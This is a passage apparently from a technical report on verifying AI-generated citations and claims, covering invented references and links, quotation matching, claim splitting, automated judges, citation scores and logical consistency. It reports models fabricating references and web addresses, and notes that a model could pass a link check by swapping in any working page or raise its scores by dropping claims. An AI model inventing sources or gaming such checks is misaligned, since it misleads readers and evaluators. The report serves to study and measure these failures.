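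Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that matched nothing in four indexes, and only 14.9% named a real paper with every detail correct. The five models released in 2026 did better, with 35.3% unmatched and 31.8% fully correct. The share of responses with invented titles ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model. Opus 4.8's rate is low partly because it declined 52.1% of the requests, and 21.3% of the references it did supply were invented. Declining is a sensible response from a model that can't look anything up, but only two of the 26 models did it often. Fifty of the 69 passages had been published with an invented reference, so the test may have been harder than citing sources in ordinary writing.

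A model may name a real paper but get its details wrong. Among references with a real title and a working identifier, the journal was right 97.1% of the time, but the list of authors was right only 51.7% of the time. When the list was wrong, the model had typically named the first author correctly and invented the others. A lookup that compares only the first author would miss these errors.

Models with web search still make such mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and leading authors for 931 real papers and asked for complete reference entries. The models got every field right in 50.9% of entries, and accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for highly cited older ones. The researchers then used a conventional program to fetch each paper's official record and had the models revise their entries against it, which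 raised the share of fully correct entries to 78.3%. Revision worked best as a separate step after the search, introducing new errors at a rate of 0.8%, compared with 4.8% when the model searched and revised together.

However, a reference that doesn't match the record may still be correct. About 13% of the papers that Rao and Callison-Burch first sampled existed both as a preprint and as a published article, often with different years. A checker has to compare a reference with each version of the paper before rejecting it.

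Agreement among models can help a reader decide which references to check first. When Naser asked ten models for references, 95.6% of the works cited by at least three models were real. Models seldom invent the same paper independently. When Topaz and colleagues gave models a passage that had been published with an invented reference, the models that invented a reference generally produced a different one. Agreement may become less useful if published invented references enter the training text of future models, because several models could then repeat the same ones.

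### Checking web addresses

A chatbot with web search often cites an address instead of a publication. A program can check one as follows.

1. Request the page, identifying the program as an ordinary browser, since many sites turn automated visitors away.
2. If the page opens, record the address as live.
3. If the site refuses access, set the address aside for a person or a real browser. A refusal usually means that the page exists.
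4. If the page is missing, look for the address in a web archive such as the Wayback Machine, which has saved copies of web pages since the 1990s. An old copy means that the link has died. If there is no copy, the model probably invented the address.

The third step prevents many false alarms. In one experiment by Rao and colleagues, 6.6% to 17% of addresses, depending on the model, returned the code for refused access, mostly from academic publishers. They opened 383 of these in a real browser, and all but 0.3% belonged to working sites. The fourth step is less certain because the archive is incomplete. A real page that was never archived would count as invented, which raises the estimate, although Rao and colleagues call their counts of invented addresses lower bounds.

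They used this method to check links from ten Google, OpenAI and Anthropic systems, all of which newer models have since replaced. Between 5% and 18% of each system's links did not work, and 3% to 13% were invented. For four OpenAI models, every broken link was invented, which suggests that these models generated addresses instead of copying them from search results. However, none of the four had more than about 400 links to check.

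Two of the ten systems were "deep research" agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. Together they invented 10.7% of their links, against 4.8% for the other eight systems. The higher rate comes mostly from Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links and invented 13.3% of them. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its links, a smaller share than most of the simpler systems.

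Broken links are easy to reduce because a model can check its links before it answers. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that does this and asked them 435 questions. The table shows the share of links that did not work.

| Model | Without the tool | In final answers with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

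The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, mainly because of paywalls and blocked access, though most of those pages existed. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, benefited much less. It called the tool but kept returning addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still broken. The experiment measured only whether links worked, and a model can pass this check by replacing a dead link with any page that opens, whether or not that page supports the claim.

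### Matching quotations

Once a checker has a saved copy of the source, it can search the copy for any words that the model puts in quotation marks. An exact character comparison can reject accurate quotations, because a scanned page may split "opened" across two lines with a hyphen, or use curly quotation marks where the model typed straight ones. Programs therefore *normalise* both texts first, removing differences that don't affect the meaning.

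*Parseltongue* normalises text in six steps, which deal with letter case, list markers, hyphens, punctuation, stopwords and spacing. Stopwords are very common words, such as "the" and "of", that search programs often ignore. The program then gives the match a confidence score and accepts the quotation if the score reaches a cut-off (0.7 in the developer's example).

Ignoring stopwords is risky because "not" is usually one of them. Suppose page 42 reads "The bridge did not open in the spring of 1931", and the model quotes it as "The bridge did open in the spring of 1931." If the program drops "not" from the page, the two sentences become identical. Even if it keeps the word, nine of the page's ten words still match in the same order, so a score based on the share of matching words would be 0.9, well above the cut-off. In a 50-word quotation, the missing "not" would lower the score by only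 0.02. A missing "not" does as much damage in a long quotation as in a short one, so no cut-off on the share of matching words can reliably catch it.

Parseltongue weights the differences between a quotation and its source. Missing punctuation brings a small penalty, while removing a word such as "not", "all" or "never" brings a heavy one. The developer's description gives neither the size of the heavy penalty nor an error rate, so anyone who adopts the program should test it on quotations with such words removed. A simpler and safer rule is to fail any quotation that differs from the source in a negation, a number, a name or a word of quantity, however well the rest matches. That rule would also catch 1913 in place of 1931. Better still, the model can give only the location of a passage and a program can copy the words, so that the model has no opportunity to misquote.

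Even an exact quotation can mislead, as the early price from page 42 did, so readers need to see the surrounding text. The forum post on easy verification proposes that a chatbot show an exact quotation from a primary source instead of a summary with links. The quotation would come with its author's name and enough context to interpret it, and one click would open the full document at that passage. A small, fast model would check the transcription, and the chatbot would label its own inferences as inferences.

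The post gives no test results for the proposal, and readers pointed out two obstacles. First, developers limit quotation for copyright reasons. One commenter reported that Claude's instructions on Anthropic's website kept quotations under 15 words and allowed only one per source, which leaves little room for context. Second, people often want a summary or explanation that nobody has written yet. The post's author agreed that most requests are like this, and suggested having the model write its explanation from the retrieved quotations and then check each claim against them. A text search can't do that check, because an explanation in new words may contain nothing that matches the source.

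## Judging whether the source supports each claim, and scoring the result

A cited page can exist and contain the quoted words without supporting the claim. Checking for support takes three steps: split the text into claims, compare each claim with its source, and turn the verdicts into a score. There are several ways to do each step, and they can give very different scores for the same text.

### Splitting a text into claims

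A program can find sentences easily, but a sentence often contains too many claims to judge as a whole. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check biographies written by ChatGPT against Wikipedia in *FActScore*. The average sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

According to *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024), a claim should state one indivisible fact, keep enough of the original to avoid ambiguity, be verifiable, and make sense without the surrounding text. These aims can conflict. *Molecular Facts* (2024) gives the example "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986", which a program could keep whole or split into three claims, about the medal, the event and the year. Splitting it makes it easier to see which part is wrong, but each claim has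 to name the athlete, and perhaps the competition, to make sense alone.

How a sentence is split into claims can determine its score. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) uses the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Suppose the source describes Babbage as an English mathematician and philosopher and doesn't mention food criticism.

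| Claims after splitting | Claims the source supports | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Babbage was a French mathematician. Babbage was a philosopher and food critic. | None | 0% |
| Babbage was a mathematician. Babbage was a philosopher. Babbage was a food critic. Babbage was French. | Mathematician, philosopher | 50% |

If a program extracted only "Babbage was a mathematician", the sentence would score 100%, because both errors would be left out. A program can also add a claim that the sentence never made. Wanner and colleagues show a bad split that includes "Charles Babbage was a dancer", which would lower the writer's score for the program's mistake.

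Wanner and colleagues ran six splitting methods on the same biographies of 500 people, written by 12 language models, and counted the resulting claims that the original sentences actually contained. The average ranged from 20.0 to 42.3 claims per biography, depending on the method, and the biographies' scores against Wikipedia also varied with the method. The method with the highest count, based on an idea from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, split each sentence into claims that state a property of one thing or a relation between two. A higher count usually means a finer and more complete split, but nobody knows the right number for a given passage. Anyone comparing two models' scores should therefore use the same method to split both texts.

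Some sentences contain nothing to check. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, wanted a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They excluded only things like a chatbot's remarks about itself and its questions to the user. *DecMetrics* (2025) would also leave out examples and hypothetical cases, such as "Imagine driving across the bridge on opening day", because counting them as unsupported claims penalises a model unfairly.

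Claims can also depend on one another. If a model invents a book and then writes that it won a prize, a checker could count one error or two. Min and colleagues had their annotators label such follow-on claims "irrelevant" without checking them against Wikipedia. But these claims still counted in the total, so each lowered the model's score as much as an unsupported claim did.

### Three kinds of judge

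People can apply the "according to" test, as 34 annotators did for Liu and colleagues, but this is slow and expensive. Min and colleagues paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour, or about $4 per biography. Pairs of annotators gave the same label in 88% to 96% of cases. Min and colleagues later scored 6,500 more biographies with a program and estimated that having people do it would have cost $26,000.

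An *entailment model* is a smaller language model trained only to decide whether one text follows from another. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) uses one called TRUE, which has 11 billion parameters. A program joins all the passages a statement cites and gives them to TRUE along with the statement. TRUE returns 1 if the statement follows from the passages and 0 if it doesn't.

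The third option is to give a general-purpose language model written instructions for judging. Under one set, from Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, the judge labels each sentence of a response as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of a source. For a supported or contradictory sentence, the judge must copy out the relevant passage so that a program can confirm that the passage exists. The judge may use outside knowledge only if it is "truly trivial". Small changes in the wording of the instructions can greatly affect the results. GPT-4o passed 98% of the responses that people had marked as ungrounded when given one prompt, and 32% when given another.

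Language models have difficulty judging a claim from the evidence alone, without using their own knowledge. In *INTEGROUND*, Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) collected statements that each need several pieces of evidence, removed some of the evidence, and asked judges whether the rest was enough. For elementary science statements, two entailment models correctly judged the remaining evidence insufficient in 79% and 84% of cases, compared with 34% for GPT-4o and 19% for a small Llama model. However, the entailment models also rejected more statements with complete evidence than GPT-4o did. They accepted 77% and 87% of these statements, while GPT-4o accepted 97%.

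Some of GPT-4o's errors are understandable. The evidence that the northern hemisphere gets most sunlight in summer includes the premise that a hemisphere is a kind of place, and most people would accept the conclusion without that premise. On three sets of questions where the missing facts were less obvious, GPT-4o rejected 75% to 85% of the incomplete cases, while the entailment models rejected 90% to 98%. The language models in this test date from 2024, but any model could make the same kind of error. For example, a judge that learned in training that the Harwick Bridge opened in 1931 may accept a citation to a page that doesn't give the date.

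### From verdicts to scores

The simplest score is the share of claims that the source supports. Min and colleagues introduced it for long texts under the name FActScore:

FActScore = supported claims ÷ all claims

A model's FActScore is the average share of supported claims across its answers, excluding questions it declined. The calculation assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these conditions, but an analysis of a company's prospects would not.

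In 2023, ChatGPT scored 58% and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 72%. Perplexity could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia articles. Many of its errors involved only a word or two, such as naming a baseball player "Pitcher of the Year" instead of "Pitcher of the Week".

FActScore takes no account of citations, so a claim can count as supported even if the text gives readers no way to find the evidence. Liu and colleagues defined two scores for the citations themselves, along with a way to combine them. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. *Citation recall* is the share of claims needing a source that their citations fully support. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, often called F1:

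harmonic mean = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

*Coverage*, the share of the source's relevant facts that the text reports correctly, measures what the text leaves out.

Suppose a model writes ten claims about the Harwick Bridge, all of which need a source. Eight of them have one citation each, and six of those citations support their claims. The source contains twelve relevant facts, and the model correctly reports six of them.

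| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | 6 supporting citations ÷ 8 citations | 0.75 |
| Citation recall | 6 supported claims ÷ 10 claims | 0.60 |
| Harmonic mean | 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ (0.75 + 0.60) | 0.67 |
| Coverage | 6 reported facts ÷ 12 relevant facts | 0.50 |

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two. A text with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.55 but a harmonic mean of 0.18, so one very good citation can't make up for a lack of others.

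The names of these scores can be confusing. Min and colleagues call FActScore a measure of "factual precision", but it counts claims, so it is closer to citation recall than to citation precision. Some studies also use "recall" for what this report calls coverage. Checking a score's numerator and denominator is safer than relying on its name.

Liu and colleagues applied their scores to sentences instead of claims, which can change the result. If the ten claims about the bridge came in five sentences of two claims each, citation recall could range from 0.2, if the four unsupported claims were spread over four sentences, to 0.6, if they filled two.

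When a claim has several citations, a page that supports only part of it counts towards precision if no other page supports the whole claim alone and the cited pages together support all of it. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with a page cited for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both count.

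Gao and colleagues automated these scores a month later in a benchmark called ALCE, with a slightly different rule. ALCE treats a citation as irrelevant if it can't support the sentence alone and the other citations still support the sentence without it. Suppose the cycling sentence cites a third page that repeats the first page's information about cardiovascular health. Liu and colleagues' rule would count all three citations, for a precision of 1. ALCE would count only the page about cholesterol, because the first and third pages each make the other unnecessary, so precision would drop to 0.33.

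In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had people check four search engines that write answers. Citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. ALCE gave broadly similar results for the models of the time. It also included a comparison relevant to post-rationalised citations. When ChatGPT answered one set of questions using five retrieved passages, its citation recall was 73.6%. When it answered from memory and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, the answers were almost as accurate, but citation recall fell to 26.7%. However, even a high score doesn't show that the model used the passage it cites.

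### FACTS Grounding

*FACTS Grounding*, a test from Google, measures whether a model can answer from a supplied document without adding anything. People wrote 1,719 prompts, each with a document, a request such as a summary or a question, and an instruction to use only the document. The documents average about 2,500 tokens and can be as long as 32,000. Half the prompts are secret so that developers can't train on them.

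A judge fails the whole response if it finds one claim that needs support from the document but lacks it. The score is therefore the share of responses with no unsupported claims, which is much lower than the share of supported claims. If each response contained ten claims, and each claim independently had a 97% chance of being supported, only 74% of responses would pass.

In the original version, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as judges, and the final score was the average of their verdicts. Jacovi and colleagues used several judges because models tend to favour their own writing, and found that the judges rated their own responses about 3% higher on average.

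A second check deals with evasive answers. A model asked for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter could reply, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." This reply is fully grounded but gives none of the reasons. The judges therefore also decide whether each response adequately answers the request, and one that doesn't counts as a failure even if it is grounded. In the original version, all three judges had to agree before a response was disqualified. Disqualifying responses this way lowered models' scores by 1% to 5% and moved the leading model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, into second place. An answer that gives only two of five reasons for the fall in revenue could still pass.

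*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the prompts but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Its December 2025 scores are the latest available for the test, although newer models have since replaced every model in the table.

| Model | Share of responses that passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
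| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 3 Pro scored below its predecessor, and GPT-5.1 scored nearly 20 points below GPT-5, though both newer models were strong in other respects. The scores are not comparable with those from the original version, in which the best model reached 83.6%, because the new judges are stricter on some kinds of error and the models tested are different. The ranking may also be biased, since the two judges come second and third in their own test and the panel no longer includes an Anthropic model. A small bias could easily reorder the models scoring between 69% and 70%, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points.

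### Links that work and pages that don't support the claim

FACTS Grounding gives the model a single document. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers (2026) tested the harder case of research agents, which search the web and write long reports with links. They gave 14 models research questions from a pool of 130. A program then paired each sentence of a report with the pages it cited, downloaded the pages and checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A language model judged topic and support.

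For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links worked. Among the 11 leading commercial models, 81% to 96% of the cited pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% supported the sentence citing them. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of support and GPT-5 Mini the lowest. The three open models generally did worse, and produced a report with usable citations for only 17% to 40% of questions. A reader who clicks a few links and finds relevant pages would overestimate how well the sources support such a report.

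Onweller and colleagues then limited two of the models to different numbers of tool calls (requests to search or open a page). The table shows the share of citations that passed the support test.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
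| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The support rate fell by an average of 42 percentage points between 2 calls and 150, while the shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models had too much material to keep track of. Claude's rate falls fairly steadily, but GPT-5.4's falls mostly before 10 calls and after 100, with a drop of only nine points in between. The figures for two calls may also rest on very few citations, since 78.6% could be 11 out of 14 and 80.0% could be four out of five. More searching probably reduces support, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

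There is also reason to doubt that the main result, 39% to 77%, measures factual accuracy, as the paper says it does. The judge failed a citation if the page contradicted the sentence or if the facts were "absent, or uncertain", so a true statement with a poorly chosen link counts the same as a false one. The result measures whether the cited pages support the sentences, and the paper doesn't separate contradictions from missing evidence.

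The support judge may not have seen the whole page. The relevance judge read only the first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. The paper gives no limit for the support judge, but in its outline of the program both judges receive the same downloaded text, so it's unclear whether the limit applied to both. This could matter a lot, because the opening of a long report usually reveals its topic, but a particular figure may be on page 30. If the support judge also stopped after 800 words, some of the gap between relevance and support would come from the cutoff. Rerunning the support test on complete pages would show whether it did.

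The way the program paired sentences with links may lower the scores further. It applied a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in the passage that had no citation. If a model wrote four sentences and cited a page only for the last one, the page had to support all four. The program also judged each link separately, so two pages that support a sentence only in combination, like those about cycling, could both fail. Other errors may raise the scores, because the judge passed facts that were only "consistent" with the page, which is a weaker condition than support. Onweller and colleagues adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with people.

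Even so, human annotators employed by Liu and colleagues also found, in 2023, that many citations don't support their claims. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe a separate audit of research agents, DeepTRACE, in which citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. They attribute the errors to retrieval programs, which look for pages that resemble a claim. A page reporting that a treatment failed resembles the claim that it worked.

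### Why a score also needs coverage

Suppose an editor cuts the ten claims about the Harwick Bridge down to one that has a supporting citation. Citation precision rises from 0.75 to 1, citation recall from 0.60 to 1, and their harmonic mean from 0.67 to 1, even though the text has become less useful. Only coverage falls, from 0.50 to 0.08, because the text now reports just one of the twelve relevant facts.

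Gao and colleagues tried a similar trick on ALCE. A program that copied the top search result and cited it got almost perfect citation scores, as did one that copied only the first two sentences. But ALCE also measures fluency and correctness separately. The first program scored poorly on fluency because the full passage was too long to read like an answer, and the second scored poorly on correctness because the two sentences left out much of what the question asked for. In commercial systems, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and how useful people found the answers. They suspected that some systems copied text closely from web pages, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant.

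Measuring coverage requires a complete list of the facts that matter, which doesn't exist for most questions. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) measures it in Formula 1 racing, where timing data record when each driver stopped, which tyres they changed to and where they finished. A program can therefore list every fact that an explanation of, say, a pit stop should contain. Santillana gave six leading models this data and asked them to explain decisions in English, Spanish and Portuguese. In the table, precision is the share of a model's claims that the data support, and the harmonic mean combines precision with coverage.

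| Model and language | Precision | Coverage | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3, Portuguese | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Portuguese | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
| Grok 4.3, English | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 |

In Portuguese, Grok had the highest precision of the six models and the lowest harmonic mean. The paper's abstract includes this result but doesn't mention that it holds only in Portuguese. In English, Grok had the highest harmonic mean. Its lead in precision in Portuguese was also tiny, at 0.887 to GPT-5.5's 0.886. In all three languages, the most precise model did not have the highest harmonic mean, which also counts coverage. The same was true in a second test with weather forecasts, though the differences were smaller because a forecast contains fewer facts to leave out.

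Santillana told five of the models, in English, to state every fact that the data could support, but average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and Grok's fell from 0.84 to 0.27. Errors in extracting claims may have contributed to the fall. Santillana also reports that, in some runs, the program that extracts claims failed without warning and recorded zeros, which lowered coverage and reversed a ranking until the answers were scored again. The extracted claims should therefore be checked by hand before concluding that asking for completeness makes answers less complete.

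Where no complete list of facts exists, people can write a short list of the essential ones. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues had annotators do this for a test with questions about images, listing the facts that a good answer should include. A response passes only if it covers these essential facts and contradicts nothing on the list or in the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on coverage, meeting that requirement in 68% of responses compared with 60% for GPT-5, but GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often, in 65% of responses compared with 59%. The list reflects the annotators' view of what matters, but readers can see it and disagree.

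Reporting the number of supported claims alongside the percentage also helps. In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) studied explanations of credit card recommendations. A conventional program chose the best cards for a customer, and a language model explained the choice, listing the evidence, names and figures behind each claim. A checker then deleted any claim that cited missing evidence, an unlisted name or figure, or the wrong type of evidence for that kind of claim, so the customer would see only the claims that passed.

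| Model and conditions | Claims that passed | Passed claims per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, summary only | 26.1% | 1.29 |
| GPT-4o mini, full evidence | 19.7% | 1.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full evidence, first attempt | 52.1% | 7.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full evidence, after one chance to correct | 54.3% | 6.67 |

GPT-4o mini had a higher percentage of verified claims without the full evidence, and Claude had a higher percentage after correcting its claims, but in both cases fewer verified claims reached the customer. When the checker sent back Claude's failed claims, the model dropped some that it couldn't fix, which raised the percentage and shortened the explanation.

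The low pass rates don't mean that most of the claims were false, because the checker treated 2400.0 and 2400.00 as different figures, and most failures in the corrected explanations came from citing the wrong type of evidence. But the comparison between percentages and counts doesn't depend on how strict the rules are. Counts have the opposite weakness to percentages, because a model can raise a count by adding trivial claims, so neither number is enough alone.

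### Kinds of support

All of these scores depend on deciding whether a source supports a claim, and most allow only yes or no. Sarkar and colleagues propose labelling the kind of support instead. Few readers have time to check every claim in a long answer, and with these labels they could start with the claims labelled as inferences.

Of the six supported claims about the Harwick Bridge, three might be quotations from the source and two might be paraphrases. The sixth might be that the bridge opened late, which follows from the source only if the agreed date was spring 1930. Citation recall is 0.60 however the claims divide among these types, but only the sixth depends on an assumption that isn't in the source. Labels would also help with judges that fill gaps from their own knowledge. A judge would have to mark such a claim as dependent on an assumption and state the assumption, rather than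 accept the claim outright, and a person could then check the assumption.

The main argument against finer labels is that people may apply them inconsistently. Liu and colleagues let annotators mark a citation as giving full, partial or no support, but Min and colleagues rejected partial support as a category because its definition can be subjective, which leads annotators to disagree. They instead split sentences into claims small enough to label yes or no. Splitting works for a sentence that combines a correct date with a wrong price, but it doesn't help with "the bridge opened late", which is already a single claim and still requires an assumption to judge.

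Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose using it to limit the number of labels. They would start with a long list of relations from linguistics and philosophy. One source is the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, which separates a claim from the data supporting it and from the *warrant*, the reason the data support the claim. They would keep a label only if trained annotators could tell it apart from the others and it made a difference to readers. They would then measure how often annotators agree, and afterwards test whether language models could apply the same labels.

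It is also unclear what a label should describe when the evidence comes from several documents. Two documents may each supply half the support, or one may support a claim while another contradicts it, and a single yes or no would hide that disagreement. Rasheed and colleagues want research agents to store links between each claim and the passages that bear on it, and to record whether each passage supports or contradicts the claim. They would also measure how openly a report shows such conflicts and how much effort a reader needs to check a claim. An answer about the bridge could then say that Ellis gives the spring of 1931 and the town's records give 14 September, and leave the reader to decide which to believe.

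## Testing whether the claims are logically consistent

Ellis dates the opening of the Harwick Bridge to spring 1931, but the town's records date it to 14 September 1931. When two claims contradict each other like this, at least one must be false, but the contradiction doesn't show which.

The absence of a contradiction proves nothing, since a model can invent a history of the bridge that is entirely consistent.

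### Counting false claims

If a text contains *k* contradictions and no claim appears in more than one of them, then at least *k* of its claims are false. This is because each contradiction contains at least one false claim that appears in none of the others.

For example, a text with 40 claims about the bridge might name two different people as its only architect and give two different final costs. It might also say that the bridge has three arches, that each spans 20 metres, and that together they span 80 metres. These seven claims form three separate contradictions, so at least three claims are false and at most 37 of the 40 (92.5%) are true. The actual share could be much lower, since the other 33 claims may also be wrong.

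If "the bridge opened in 1931" contradicts ten other claims, it may be the only false one. In general, the minimum number of false claims is the smallest number that must be deleted to remove every contradiction. Counting only contradictions that have no claims in common can underestimate this minimum. Suppose three claims put the opening in 1931, 1932 and 1933. Any two of them conflict, but every pair shares a claim with every other pair, so the count is one. At least two of the claims must be false, because at most one of the years can be right.

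All of this assumes that the contradictions are real. If the bridge opened to pedestrians in the spring and to cars in September, Ellis and the town's records are both correct, and it was a mistake to treat them as contradictory because they refer to different openings.

### Four measures

Researchers can also test a checker, or the model itself, by asking about related claims and seeing whether the verdicts fit together.

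| Measure | Rule | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Accept exactly one of "A" and "not A". | The checker accepts both "The bridge opened in 1931" and "The bridge did not open in 1931". |
| Conjunction | Accept "A and B" if, and only if, you accept A and accept B. | It accepts "The bridge opened in 1931 and has three arches" but rejects "The bridge has three arches". |
| Transitivity | If you accept that A is older than B and B is older than C, accept that A is older than C. | It accepts that the bridge is older than the town hall and the town hall older than the station, but rejects that the bridge is older than the station. |
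| Probability | P(A) and P(not A) must sum to 1. | It gives a probability of 0.80 that the bridge opened in 1931 and 0.35 that it did not. |

For negation and conjunction, the score is the share of tests in which the verdicts obey the rule. For transitivity, only tests in which the checker accepts both starting claims count, since the rule requires nothing otherwise. If it accepts both in 50 tests and accepts the conclusion in 45 of those, it scores 0.90. For probability, the usual choice is the average size of the error:

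error = |P(A) + P(not A) − 1|

The error in the table's example is 0.15, and a perfect score is 0. The probabilities of two claims also limit the probability that both are true. If P(A) is 0.8 and P(B) is 0.7, P(A and B) can't be above 0.7 or below 0.5.

A useless checker can get a perfect score on any of these measures. One that accepts every claim never breaks the rules for conjunction and transitivity. One that assigns every claim a probability of 0.5 satisfies the probability rule. A checker that gets every verdict wrong is perfectly consistent on negation, because it accepts whichever of a claim and its negation is false and rejects the other. Evaluations should therefore report accuracy alongside consistency.

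### Consistency in fact-checking

Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025) reported both in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*. They tested three small open models on facts from *knowledge graphs*, databases that store each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Vietnam, capital, Hanoi". For each fact, a program gave the model related entries from the graph, and the model had to say whether the fact was correct. Some questions joined two facts with "and" or "or".

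The table shows the results for two of the three graphs, Freebase and NELL. Each cell gives accuracy, then consistency.

| Model and graph | True fact and false alternative | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, Freebase | 0.90, 0.81 | 0.61, 0.67 | 0.73, 0.73 |
| Llama2-13B, NELL | 0.88, 0.76 | 0.38, 0.69 | 0.73, 0.73 |
| Llama2-7B, Freebase | 0.87, 0.76 | 0.39, 0.47 | 0.78, 0.83 |
| Llama2-7B, NELL | 0.71, 0.44 | 0.26, 0.71 | 0.75, 0.95 |
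| Gemma-2B, Freebase | 0.82, 0.66 | 0.45, 0.70 | 0.73, 0.91 |
| Gemma-2B, NELL | 0.81, 0.62 | 0.33, 0.78 | 0.75, 0.98 |

On NELL, Llama2-7B was wrong about 74% of the "and" claims, yet its verdicts were consistent 71% of the time, probably because it accepted nearly every compound claim. If half the single facts are true and a program pairs them at random, a quarter of the "and" claims and three quarters of the "or" claims will be true, so a model that always answered yes would have accuracies of 0.25 and 0.75. Llama2-7B's accuracies were 0.26 and 0.75.

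Some of Llama2-7B's inconsistencies were plain errors of logic. It accepted a claim that joined two true facts, one linking artistic gymnastics to Brazil and the other listing it as a sport at the 2012 Olympics. When asked about each fact separately, it rejected the one about Brazil.

The scores in the first column are harder to interpret. Ghosh and colleagues formed the "negation" of a fact by replacing its object, so "Vietnam, capital, Hanoi" became "Vietnam, capital, Sorkh Qaleh". The measure counts a model that rejects both as inconsistent. Such a model is wrong about Hanoi but has not contradicted itself, since some third city could be the capital. The measure also adds little information beyond accuracy. Every inconsistent pair contains exactly one wrong verdict, so if a model rarely gets both wrong, its consistency must be close to twice its accuracy minus one. For accuracies of 0.90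 and 0.71, this formula gives consistencies of 0.80 and 0.42, and the measured figures were 0.81 and 0.44.

Ghosh and colleagues then trained the models further on facts from Freebase. Average accuracy across all three graphs rose from 0.69 to 0.88, and consistency rose from 0.74 to 0.88. But Llama2-7B's consistency on NELL's "or" claims fell from 0.95 to 0.78. If the model had scored 0.95 by accepting almost every claim, its score would be expected to fall once it learned to reject some. Telling Llama2-13B to answer yes only if the fact was in the supplied entries did not help, and its consistency on single facts dropped by two to four points. The researchers found that instructions tended to be enough for two larger models, Llama2-70B and GPT-4o.

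They prove that a model that is right about both a claim and its negation must be consistent. They also argue that a consistent model is easier to check and gives users extra confidence, but consistency doesn't imply correctness, since a consistent model can be wrong about both the claim and its negation.

### Belnap's four values

In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so one pair of contradictory entries in a database would let a program derive anything. Suppose a database contains "the bridge opened in 1931" and "the bridge did not open in 1931". The first entry implies that either the bridge opened in 1931 or Paris is in Spain. The second entry rules out the bridge opening in 1931, so it follows that Paris is in Spain.

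In 1977 the philosopher Nuel Belnap described a logic for computers whose information is incomplete or contradictory. It records evidence for a claim separately from evidence against it, which gives four possible values.

| Evidence for | Evidence against | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True |
| No | Yes | False |
| Yes | Yes | Both |
| No | No | Neither |

Negating a claim swaps the evidence for it with the evidence against it. Evidence for "A and B" requires evidence for each part, while evidence against either part is evidence against the whole. For example, if A is "both" and B is "neither", then "A and B" is false, because there is evidence against A and none for B. The argument about the moon no longer works, because evidence against an opening in 1931 does not cancel the evidence for it.

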